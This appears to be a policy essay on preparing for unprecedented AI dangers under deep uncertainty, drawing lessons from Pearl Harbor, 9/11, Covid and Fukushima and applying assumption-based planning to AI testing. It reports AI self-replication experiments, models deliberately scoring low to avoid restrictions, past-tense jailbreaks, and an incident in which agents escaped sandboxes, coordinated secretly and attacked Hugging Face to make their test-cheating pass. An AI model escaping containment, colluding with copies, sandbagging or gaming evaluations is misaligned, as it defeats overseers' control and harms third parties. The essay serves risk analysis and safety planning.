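# Preparing for unprecedented AI catastrophes under deep uncertainty

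## What deep uncertainty is, and why new AI dangers involve it

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. Policy analysts use the term for long-range problems such as climate change, water supply and transport, where forecasts have often failed. Some dangers from advanced artificial intelligence are even more uncertain, because they have never occurred and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Governments still have to decide what to spend, what to forbid and when to step in, and a mistake could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a national or global scale.

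Suppose, as an example of ordinary planning, that a flood agency has a hundred years of gauge readings for a river. Water came over the town's levee four times in that period, causing an average of £50 million in damage each time in today's prices. The agency can therefore expect about £2 million in damage a year and compare that with the price of a higher levee. By contrast, a government has no such record of past cases when deciding what to do about an AI system that copies itself to rented computers and keeps running there after its developer has switched off the original.

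The event is easy enough to define. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on tests of AI models, describes self-replication as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the software it needs to run. The ministers have none of the other information they would need to set a budget.

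### From risk to unawareness

Risk, in safety engineering, has three parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give them as a scenario of what can happen, the likelihood of that scenario and its consequences. The flood agency has all three. An insurer might write its position as a compound Poisson model, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, also take as their starting point for AI:

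X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss over t years, N(t) is the number of floods in that time, and each Z is the damage from one flood. If floods arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and their sizes do not depend on how many occur, the expected loss is λ × t × the average Z. With λ at 0.04, that gives the £2 million a year. The chance of at least one flood in thirty years is 1 − e^(−0.04 × 30), or about 70 per cent.

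The agency knows what it is measuring, but these figures are less precise than they look. Four floods in a century are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about one to about ten per century. The calculation also assumes that rainfall over the next hundred years will resemble that of the last hundred, which a warming climate puts in doubt.

Without λ, the decision-maker faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. The decision-maker can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Suppose the ministers' advisers could list everything that might follow once the system starts copying itself: the copies run out of money and stop, hosting companies find and delete them, or the copies spread and disrupt other services. The advisers would still have no frequencies for these three outcomes.

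Giving every outcome the same probability does not remove deep uncertainty, because the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. Some people doubt that deep uncertainty is a separate condition. In a comment on *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that someone who can do no better may give each of n outcomes a probability of 1/n and legitimately use that distribution to calculate expected utility. The arithmetic is valid, but the estimate can change without any new facts about AI. If "the copies spread" is one of three outcomes, it gets a probability of one third. If it is split into "spread within one country" and "spread across borders", there are four outcomes, and the probability of spread rises to one half.

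Deep uncertainty involves more than unknown probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or agree on: the conceptual model of how a system's driving forces relate, the probability distributions for its variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association of professionals who work on such decisions, uses nearly the same definition and adds the question of which consequences to consider.

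The self-copying example shows most clearly how experts can disagree over the model, and they already do. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, argued that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thought the models' size would give them away, since sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every new machine is easy to notice. Fairly ordinary monitoring would stop the spread if O'Reilly is right, but not if Ladish is. Ministers cannot work out how much another million pounds of monitoring would help until they settle that dispute or find a way around it.

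Unawareness means not having thought of a possible outcome. Carpenter and colleagues call it "radical uncertainty", a term they take from John Kay and Mervyn King. Suppose the advisers considered what the copies might do but not what frightened hosting companies might do. The companies then suspend thousands of accounts that look suspicious, which takes down a hospital booking system. This loss has no Z in the insurer's sum, so it counts as zero in the total. More accurate probabilities for the outcomes already on the list would not correct this omission.

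### Observed, imagined and not yet imagined

Carpenter and colleagues sort events into three classes: observed events, which have happened; imagined events, which someone has described but which have not happened; and events that nobody has conceived, which they label *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Events can move only towards the observed class. Given unlimited time, every possible event would eventually be observed, but planners have limited time, so the paper proposes "dark speculation", in which teams write catastrophe scenarios for underwriters to price. The model also assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event, though real governments sometimes do.

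An event's class depends on how precisely one describes it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sketches an imagined event, in which an agent earns money, pays for its own cloud computers and copies itself onto more of them once its savings pass a set budget. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) is closer to the border. It covers software agents that acquire server space and multiply, which the experimenters ran against a replica of the server market before full live deployment. In May 2026, Palisade's paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported self-replication by language models in controlled tests.

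AI models have copied themselves in a laboratory. Futurism reported that the Palisade researchers had instructed the models to do so, in an environment with deliberately placed vulnerabilities. O'Reilly, who likened many such test environments to "soft jelly", knew of no case in the wild. The experiment shows that models can copy themselves under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often they would do so and persist for months despite the efforts of developers, hosting companies and police to stop them.

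In older fields, most harms have been observed before. Carpenter and colleagues draw a comparison with the regulation of medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and roughly how much harm it does, but not how often a given dose will cause it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make it possible to count such cases. A planner who relies on past records when a harm has never been recorded falls into what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event in the past is the worst that can happen. The flood agency would then build its levee exactly as high as the worst recorded flood, and the ministers, with no record to go on, would make no preparations.

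### Why AI dangers resist prediction

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose AI system has no specific purpose or dose, and the same model may write software, answer medical questions and act for a customer online. In earlier work cited by Carpenter and colleagues, Shevlane and others warned that users may find new applications after release and that it is difficult to anticipate every path to extreme harm. Carpenter and colleagues think "impossible" is more accurate than "difficult". They concede that, strictly speaking, it is also impossible to anticipate every harm from a medicine, but a medicine's likely failures are few enough to manage.

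Capabilities also change faster than official assessments can follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, came out in February and relied on evidence published before December 2025. It judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks that guard access to cloud computers. The Palisade tests followed in May. Then on 12 October Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned about small models. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps. The version on the Utah news site KSL adds that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto devices such as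 smart ovens and television boxes.

These results do not show a single trend, because an identity check, a planted vulnerability and a simplified test are different hurdles. O'Reilly's argument depends on models being large and therefore noisy, so a small model that could replicate would weaken it. The argument still has some force for now, because models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process, according to Reuters.

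Even the speed of AI progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Palisade paper, citing a 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR, puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

Testing is less helpful because a model's behaviour in tests is not a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other experiments, models scored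 lower than usual on capability tests after reading that high scores would bring restrictions. The experimenters created that incentive, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary testing, but it does show that a model can score low either because it lacks a capability or because it is performing below its ability.

Touzet and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers make these systems. Training fits billions or trillions of numbers to data, and no engineer designs the parts, so there is no blueprint for predicting what a model will do in a new setting. Touzet and colleagues expect the resulting uncertainty to last as long as developers use this method.

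Attackers add to the uncertainty because they change their methods in response to new safeguards, whereas rain doesn't respond to a higher levee. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past the safety training of some models just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A single reassuring test can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack and gained little from a language model. They ask whether the same teams would find other ways to use one later.

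Interaction among AI systems adds dangers that no test of a single system can find. Agents that divide up a task can pass errors to one another, and agents built on the same model can fail together. The insurer's formula treats losses as independent. If two services each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month and fail independently, the chance that both fail in that month is 0.01 per cent. If every failure comes from a fault in a model they share, both fail together and the chance is 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence of such failures in deployed multi-agent systems remains limited, so this reason rests more on analysis than on observed cases.

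### The futures that experts consider open

Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), all of which they consider plausible. In the first, progress stalls, much as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960, and AI systems still need people to prompt and check them. In the second, progress slows, as antibiotic discovery did, and the systems resemble useful assistants. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and the systems complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates, and the systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise their own broad goals as circumstances change.

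The four scenarios pose different problems for the ministers. Copies of a system from the first would probably lose track of what they were doing and stop running when a bill went unpaid. Copies from the last could look for income, negotiate with hosting companies and respond to attempts to remove them. The wider danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Some experts consider the severe versions implausible, while others think even human extinction is possible. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

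### Unlikely, unfamiliar, or of unknown likelihood

Much of the argument about such dangers confuses three properties that can occur separately. An unlikely event has a low probability, but that probability may be well known. Hydrologists, for example, are thoroughly familiar with floods that come once in two hundred years. An unfamiliar event lacks close precedents, but it need not be improbable. O'Reilly thought the Palisade test was probably the first time a model had shown it could exploit vulnerabilities to copy itself onto a new server, but he was not greatly surprised, because malware has copied itself between machines for decades.

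An event of unknown likelihood may be familiar or new. Criminals' use of cloned voices to trick people into transferring money is well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common it is. Persistent self-copying by an AI system would be new, and its likelihood is also unknown. Neither property makes it likely or unlikely, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it because it has never happened, or to assume a high likelihood because there is no reliable estimate.

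### The order of the work

Preparation starts when somebody sees an early test result and gets it to a person with authority. Officials then list the danger beside floods and pandemics, so that it is considered for the same staff and money, and imagine what the list still leaves out. They have nothing definite enough to estimate until they have done this. Even a rough estimate lets them weigh the danger against likelier harms that need the same funds. They can then prepare, preferably with measures that work in several of the OECD's futures, and decide beforehand what evidence would make them act. The steps seldom follow a tidy order, and everyone may have to return to the list after a new test result. But if nobody passes on the warning or writes it down, those who would estimate the danger and weigh it against other harms never learn of it.

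## How institutional expectations filter out warnings

A warning about a new danger usually goes to people who already have other dangers to watch for. An army, a health ministry or a nuclear regulator hires specialists in the threats it expects and designs its budgets and reporting forms around those threats. Official inquiries into disasters have repeatedly found that somebody had useful information beforehand but that it changed nothing. One explanation is that an organisation's expectations filter what its staff notice and take seriously.

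Institutional expectations filter out warnings in stages, as they did for the American forces in Hawaii in 1941. An organisation starts by expecting certain dangers. Officials in Washington thought Japan would most likely attack in Southeast Asia, while General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, worried mainly about sabotage. The organisation then collects information on the dangers it expects, so Short's men watched for saboteurs. When new information arrives, staff fit it into a category they already have. On 27 November, Washington warned Short that Japan might take hostile action at any moment. He took this as a reason to guard against sabotage, and his men parked their aircraft close together, where sentries could protect them.

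Finally, staff discount warnings that still do not fit their expectations. Early on 7 December 1941, two radar operators reported a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer on duty correctly believed that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. Japanese aircraft reached Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

Short and the duty officer gave the warnings they received the most ordinary explanation they had, rather than discarding them. This mistake is hard to notice from inside an institution, because guards who watch for saboteurs will report on saboteurs, and a lack of reports about an air attack may only mean that few people are looking for one.

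The same thing could happen with Jamieson O'Reilly's comparison of self-copying AI models to malware. He may be right, but if such a model can change its methods in ways ordinary malware cannot, a team that treats it as malware will look for the wrong signs.

### Pearl Harbor and the unfamiliar

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at RAND, wrote the best-known study of the attack. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) reconstructs the intelligence as officials saw it beforehand. The Americans could read Japanese codes, and Washington predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But the evidence pointing to Hawaii was scattered across agencies, among many other signs that pointed to an advance southward or into Siberia.

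She called the useful pieces signals and the rest noise. She later defined a signal as a piece of evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention, and noise as the background of irrelevant or inconsistent signs that obscures it (reprinted by the business consultancy SKMurphy, 2018). The two are easy to tell apart afterwards, but at the time there was good evidence for "all the wrong interpretations" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Some of those interpretations were partly correct, since Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor.

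Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officials' expectations affected which warning signs they took seriously. *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, written for the CIA by L. B. Kirkpatrick, highlights Wohlstetter's remark that people attend to signals that support what they already expect of an enemy. None of the last-minute estimates of Japan's targets included Pearl Harbor. Three earlier alerts that year also affected how people reacted in December. Only a few officials saw the decoded messages, and only briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them in the same way. *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA article by Northridge, places more emphasis than Wohlstetter does on national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

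The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, thought the American government had been unusually alert and had simply expected the wrong thing. Planners, he argued, tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. The planners have not seriously considered a certain event.
2. An event that they have not seriously considered looks strange to them.
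3. An event that looks strange is improbable.
4. An improbable event does not need serious consideration.
5. Therefore the planners need not seriously consider this event.

The mistake is to infer that an event is improbable because it looks strange. How strange an event looks depends on what the planners have thought about before, whereas the probability of a Japanese raid depended on Japan's ships, aims and willingness to take risks. It is also doubtful that planners can ignore improbable events, since a rare flood may still justify a levee, but the argument would fail even if they could. The argument is also circular, because the planners' initial neglect of the event leads them to keep neglecting it without learning anything about Japan.

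When conditions are stable, the fact that an event has never been seen is some evidence that it is rare. An engineer who has watched one river for forty years has some reason to think that a flood unlike any she has seen is rare. Lack of precedent is much weaker evidence when an enemy picks a move because nobody expects it, or when a technology changes faster than anyone can gain experience of it.

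Schelling also applied conditional probability to Pearl Harbor. A raid there was a long shot, he wrote, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the raid was hardly reckless. Suppose an analyst in the summer of 1941 gives war a 20 per cent chance, and a raid on Hawaii a 25 per cent chance if war comes. The chance of a raid is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. By the end of November peace talks have stalled, and the analyst raises the chance of war to 90 per cent. The chance of a raid is now about 22 per cent, although no new information about Hawaii has arrived. These figures are invented, but they show how an analyst who once dismissed the raid as improbable could keep dismissing it long after that stopped being reasonable.

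Schelling called the underlying danger a "poverty of expectations", "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar ...". He did not think planners could easily overcome it, because the people whose plans count are very busy and also have to negotiate with allies and defend budgets, for which they need to focus on a few vivid, simple dangers.

### Disasters that build up, and plans that reassure

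Barry Turner, a British sociologist, found a similar pattern in accidents, where no enemy is hiding its intentions as Japan was. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he drew on 84 official British accident reports. In his account, a disaster begins with accepted beliefs about hazards and precautions to match. During an incubation period that often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misunderstand them. A final event sets off the disaster and exposes the mismatch between the beliefs and reality. After the rescue and an inquiry, people change their beliefs.

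One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh mining village where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. The coal industry had elaborate precautions against dangers underground but no comparable system for its tips. Tips in the area had slid before, and local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But Coal Board staff associated safety with work underground, and they assumed that outsiders who complained did not understand the industry.

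Turner's account explains how a recorded warning can go unheeded for years without anyone concealing it. However, he worked from inquiries into disasters, so he could not say how many organisations overlook as much without having a disaster. An incubation period is therefore much easier to recognise afterwards than while it is happening.

A written plan can make an institution more likely to filter out warnings. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for events so large or so new that nobody has the experience to know whether the plans would work. Organisations write them partly to persuade the public, regulators and themselves that they are in control. To do this, planners often liken the unknown task to a known one. American civil defence officials compared evacuating cities before a nuclear war with evacuating them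 before a hurricane, which assumed that the roads, drivers and warning time would be much the same.

Clarke also studied the oil industry's plans for Alaska, under which equipment was supposed to reach a large spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, it took more than twice as long, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Before the accident, the industry could have answered anyone who worried aloud about a spill of that size by pointing to the plans. Clarke's argument does not depend on the planners having lied. Many of them probably believed in their plans and so had little reason to test them.

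### September 11: hijackers who would want to bargain

American aviation security officials expected bombs on aircraft, or hijackers who would land and make demands. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, records several occasions when people had considered that a plane itself might be used as a weapon. In 1995 an accomplice in a plot against airliners told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In 1998 American intelligence received an uncorroborated report that a Libyan group hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. The same year Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists flew a Learjet full of explosives towards Washington.

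In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking as one possible attack by Osama bin Laden's followers. They judged it unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" in which al-Qaeda could negotiate the release of prisoners. The analysts assumed that suicide hijackers would want to negotiate, as earlier hijackers had. But al-Qaeda and other groups had already carried out suicide truck bombings, which offered no chance to negotiate either.

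Other warnings went no further because no one was assigned to look for them. Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a method against surprise attack: imagine how an enemy might strike, choose signs that would reveal the preparations, collect information on those signs, and build defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied this method to aircraft used as weapons, so no list of signs included flight training. In July 2001 an FBI agent reported possible terrorist interest in flight schools in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the CIA's leaders received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". According to the 9/11 Commission, the news had no effect on warning, and the methods for preventing surprise "were not really tried".

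Military planners likewise considered hijackings only of aircraft arriving from overseas, which would leave time to send up fighters. When someone proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, the organisers rejected it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

The 9/11 Commission listed imagination first among four failures, alongside policy, capabilities and management. Its evidence suggests a narrower diagnosis, since several agencies had imagined the attack but none had worked out what to do about it. Expectations don't explain everything either. The CIA's director knew about Moussaoui weeks before the FBI's own head of counterterrorism did, because information wasn't passed on. Expectations of scale may have mattered more. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, and even Richard Clarke wrote of hundreds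 of dead when he urged his superiors, a week before the attacks, to imagine the aftermath of one.

### Britain's influenza plan

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, though in 2019 many people there and abroad thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Influenza was the biggest predictable threat among infectious diseases, and Hallett thought it understandable that planners put it first, but she criticised them for in effect excluding everything else.

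There had been plenty of warning that a coronavirus could be dangerous. SARS infected 8,096 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. MERS, which appeared in 2012, killed about a third of its known patients, and in 2015 a single traveller started a large outbreak in South Korean hospitals. British scientists had called coronaviruses a "clear and present danger". Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice in 2016 and asked for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation.

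These warnings reached the planners, who fitted them into existing categories. They expected influenza to spread too fast to stop, so their 2011 strategy concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. They saw SARS and MERS as deadly diseases that hospitals could contain, and only nine people in Britain had caught either. COVID-19 fitted neither category, because it was a coronavirus that people without symptoms could spread, as they do with influenza. Britain had no system for testing, tracing and isolating that it could expand enough, and ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when the virus arrived.

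That strategy also fits Lee Clarke's description of plans that assume one threat resembles another. The strategy stated that its influenza plans could be adapted to another disease such as SARS, but a plan for living with an infection is of limited use to officials who need to stop one. Hallett also found that advisers suffered from groupthink and lacked the freedom to dissent, and that ministers did not challenge them enough. The way the official risk assessment scored single scenarios also contributed to the problem.

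### Fukushima: a calculation that waited for review

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. In 2002 it estimated that the plant would face tsunamis no higher than 5.7 metres, based largely on well-recorded past tsunamis. The same year, a government earthquake research body concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that one would happen somewhere along the trench within thirty years.

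In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Executives asked Japan's civil engineering society to review the method and ordered no protection in the meantime. The company gave the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 or 15 metres flooded the site and knocked out most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

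In 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. It called the accident man-made and the regulator a captive of the industry it supervised. TEPCO had an interest in doubting the warning, since taking it seriously could have meant shutting reactors, paying for expensive works and helping opponents in court. Fukushima is the case with the most specific warning, but also the one where it is hardest to tell whether the warning was discounted because of honest expectations or self-interest.

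### How much of this is hindsight

The political scientist Richard Betts argued that these failures look more avoidable than they were because readers already know how they ended. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he held that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. Leaders often reject correct estimates, and in those cases better analysis would not have helped. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts the idea that accurate signals always exist before a major failure. If so, an inquiry needs more than the existence of such a signal to show negligence.

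Acting on every warning would also overwhelm an institution. Richard Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that there had been tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings of terrorist threats. The Counterterrorist Center's analytic group had 30 to 40 people. If there were 100,000 warnings and each took one analyst a working day to check, 35 analysts working 220 days a year would need about 13 years to check them all.

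False alarms also damage credibility. Israel's military command thought war was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers when he was right. Hallett warns that surveillance for new diseases also risks "crying wolf". An analyst who holds back a warning avoids that risk but may lose the time needed to act. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes this as a choice between alerting a superior now and waiting for more evidence.

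A good record of predictions doesn't show who was right to worry. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of being wrong only twice. He was right in 46 of 48 forecasts, but the two errors were the world wars. Inquiries make the record look poor because they examine failures. According to War Room, a US Army War College podcast on which Betts appeared, intelligence successes are far more numerous but attract less attention.

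Hindsight can also exaggerate what a response would have achieved. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable for the Fukushima disaster. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed from the 2008 calculation would not have stopped the real tsunami, which was larger in extent and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought that watertight buildings could have protected the plant's power supply. Richard Clarke conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the September 11 attacks even if the government had adopted it at once.

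Expectations determine which possibilities an institution bothers to check, and it may leave one unchecked even after its own staff have described it and checking would be easy. This claim holds up better than the broader claim that institutions receive plain warnings and are too narrow-minded to read them, which these objections defeat and Pearl Harbor in particular does not support. We can test the narrower claim without relying on the outcome by asking whether the reason for dismissing a warning was good at the time. The FAA's reason would have been poor even if no attack had followed, because it assumed that al-Qaeda would want to talk. TEPCO had a fair case for reviewing the science before paying for a seawall, but a much weaker one for leaving its backup power exposed while it waited. British planners were right to put influenza first, but that did not justify going without a contact-tracing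 system that could grow.

The filter is also only one cause of surprise. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists deception, preoccupation with current events and bureaucratic obstacles as well as the assumption that an event cannot happen. Reforms that encourage dissent address part of the problem. The UK government has opened its national risk assessment to more outside challenge since Hallett reported, though Betts gives reason to doubt that such changes last. The United States tried to strengthen its warning system in 1992, after the Gulf War, but the measures languished under later CIA directors.

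Wohlstetter did not expect better analysis to remove the uncertainty, and concluded that plans must work despite it. Stronger cockpit doors, for example, which airlines fitted only after September 2001, would have made it harder to seize an aircraft whether the hijackers meant to bargain or crash the plane.

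## How fixed assumptions about AI are found and tested

Planners who cannot predict the next danger can still identify what an existing plan assumes. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning from this idea for the US Army at the end of the Cold War. The Army had been projecting current trends into a single most likely future. After the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future was very likely, so Dewar, Builder and colleagues started from the plan and asked what had to stay true for it to work (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book, many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that leaders did not expect to fail or had forgotten they were making.

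The method is applied to a plan. Suppose an AI company wants to test how well a model can break into computers before releasing it. The company switches off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, because they would hide its real ability. It then gives many copies of the model a set of hacking exercises inside sandboxes, which are virtual computers with no internet access.

### The five steps

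The planners first list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues count any claim about the future that the plan rests on as an assumption, whether or not it is true, because planners tend to defend their firmest beliefs as facts. The planners then suppose that each assumption is false and see how much of the plan would have to change. If much of it would, the assumption is load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations, but its plan would have changed little if it had fought alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, and its plan would have been in serious trouble without them. In the AI company's plan, the isolation of the sandboxes is load-bearing because, if it fails, a model without safeguards can reach other people's computers.

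The most important assumptions in a plan are often unstated. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in one Army plan, 15 of which the Army had stated. Among the examples they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. They suggest looking for choices in the plan and asking what would make each one right. For example, the AI company's choice to remove the safeguards makes sense only if nothing the model does can leave the sandbox. Gaps in a plan can also reveal assumptions. If a plan has no procedure for a model that gets out, its writers probably assumed that none would.

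Next, the planners look for vulnerable assumptions, those that a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers, whether or not that event is likely. To keep experts from extrapolating from current news, Dewar and colleagues told them to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army was for, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible and relevant. Planners need insiders to find the assumptions, but outsiders may be better at seeing how those assumptions could fail.

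An outsider might notice that the sandbox test is safe only if the model cannot escape the sandbox, yet the company is running the test because it doesn't know how well the model can break into computers.

The third step is to choose signposts, observable developments that show an assumption weakening. Dewar and colleagues take an example from Peter Schwartz's account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. A proposed gas platform would be profitable only if European governments kept limiting imports of cheap Soviet gas, and they might lift those limits if the Soviet Union reformed. Shell's planners therefore listed possible reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his adviser. Most signposts are less clear than this appointment, and an adversary may fake them.

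The last two steps are shaping and hedging. A shaping action protects the assumption, or hastens its failure if that would be welcome. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the failure. Hedging takes more effort because the planners have to plan again as though the assumption had already failed. After the second step, the planners can take the remaining three in any order.

Applied to three assumptions in the sandbox plan, the steps might give the following:

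| Assumption | What could overturn it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | An unknown flaw in software the sandboxes use, or a wrong setting | Any connection to an outside address | Attack the sandbox continually and repair what fails | Monitor the model's reasoning and actions throughout the test |
| Copies of the model cannot communicate | A service that several copies share | A message from one copy in a place another can read | Give each copy its own separate service | Plan for a group of copies, with more ability than any one of them |
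| Staff will stop a test that goes wrong | An alert that goes to people who don't know what it means | An alert that staff close without repairing the cause | Decide who can stop a test | Stop the test automatically after a severe alert |

The table is easy to fill in now, because all three assumptions failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on these models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Such a test shows that a sandbox withstands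 the attacks its testers thought of, but the plan depended on it withstanding the model's attacks.

The agents' separation from one another mattered at least as much as their separation from the internet. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents had done. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents divided up the work and reached results that none could have reached alone, so even an accurate estimate of what one agent could do would have understated what they could do together.

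OpenAI also hadn't planned for what agents would do with exercises they could not complete. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages. Some exercises were impossible because the people who wrote them had made a mistake. Few agents gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort.

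*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, lists five wrong assumptions she started with. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, and had suspected that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were garbled. She had also thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to generate them. Most of those that attacked were looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating pass. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because keeping answers off the internet would not have removed the motive that METR describes.

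### Who had noticed, and what changed

The isolation had failed more than six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents first messaged each other on 12 May, during a training run, and first succeeded in using one internal service to reach the internet on 26 May. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found agents on the internet that should not have had access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

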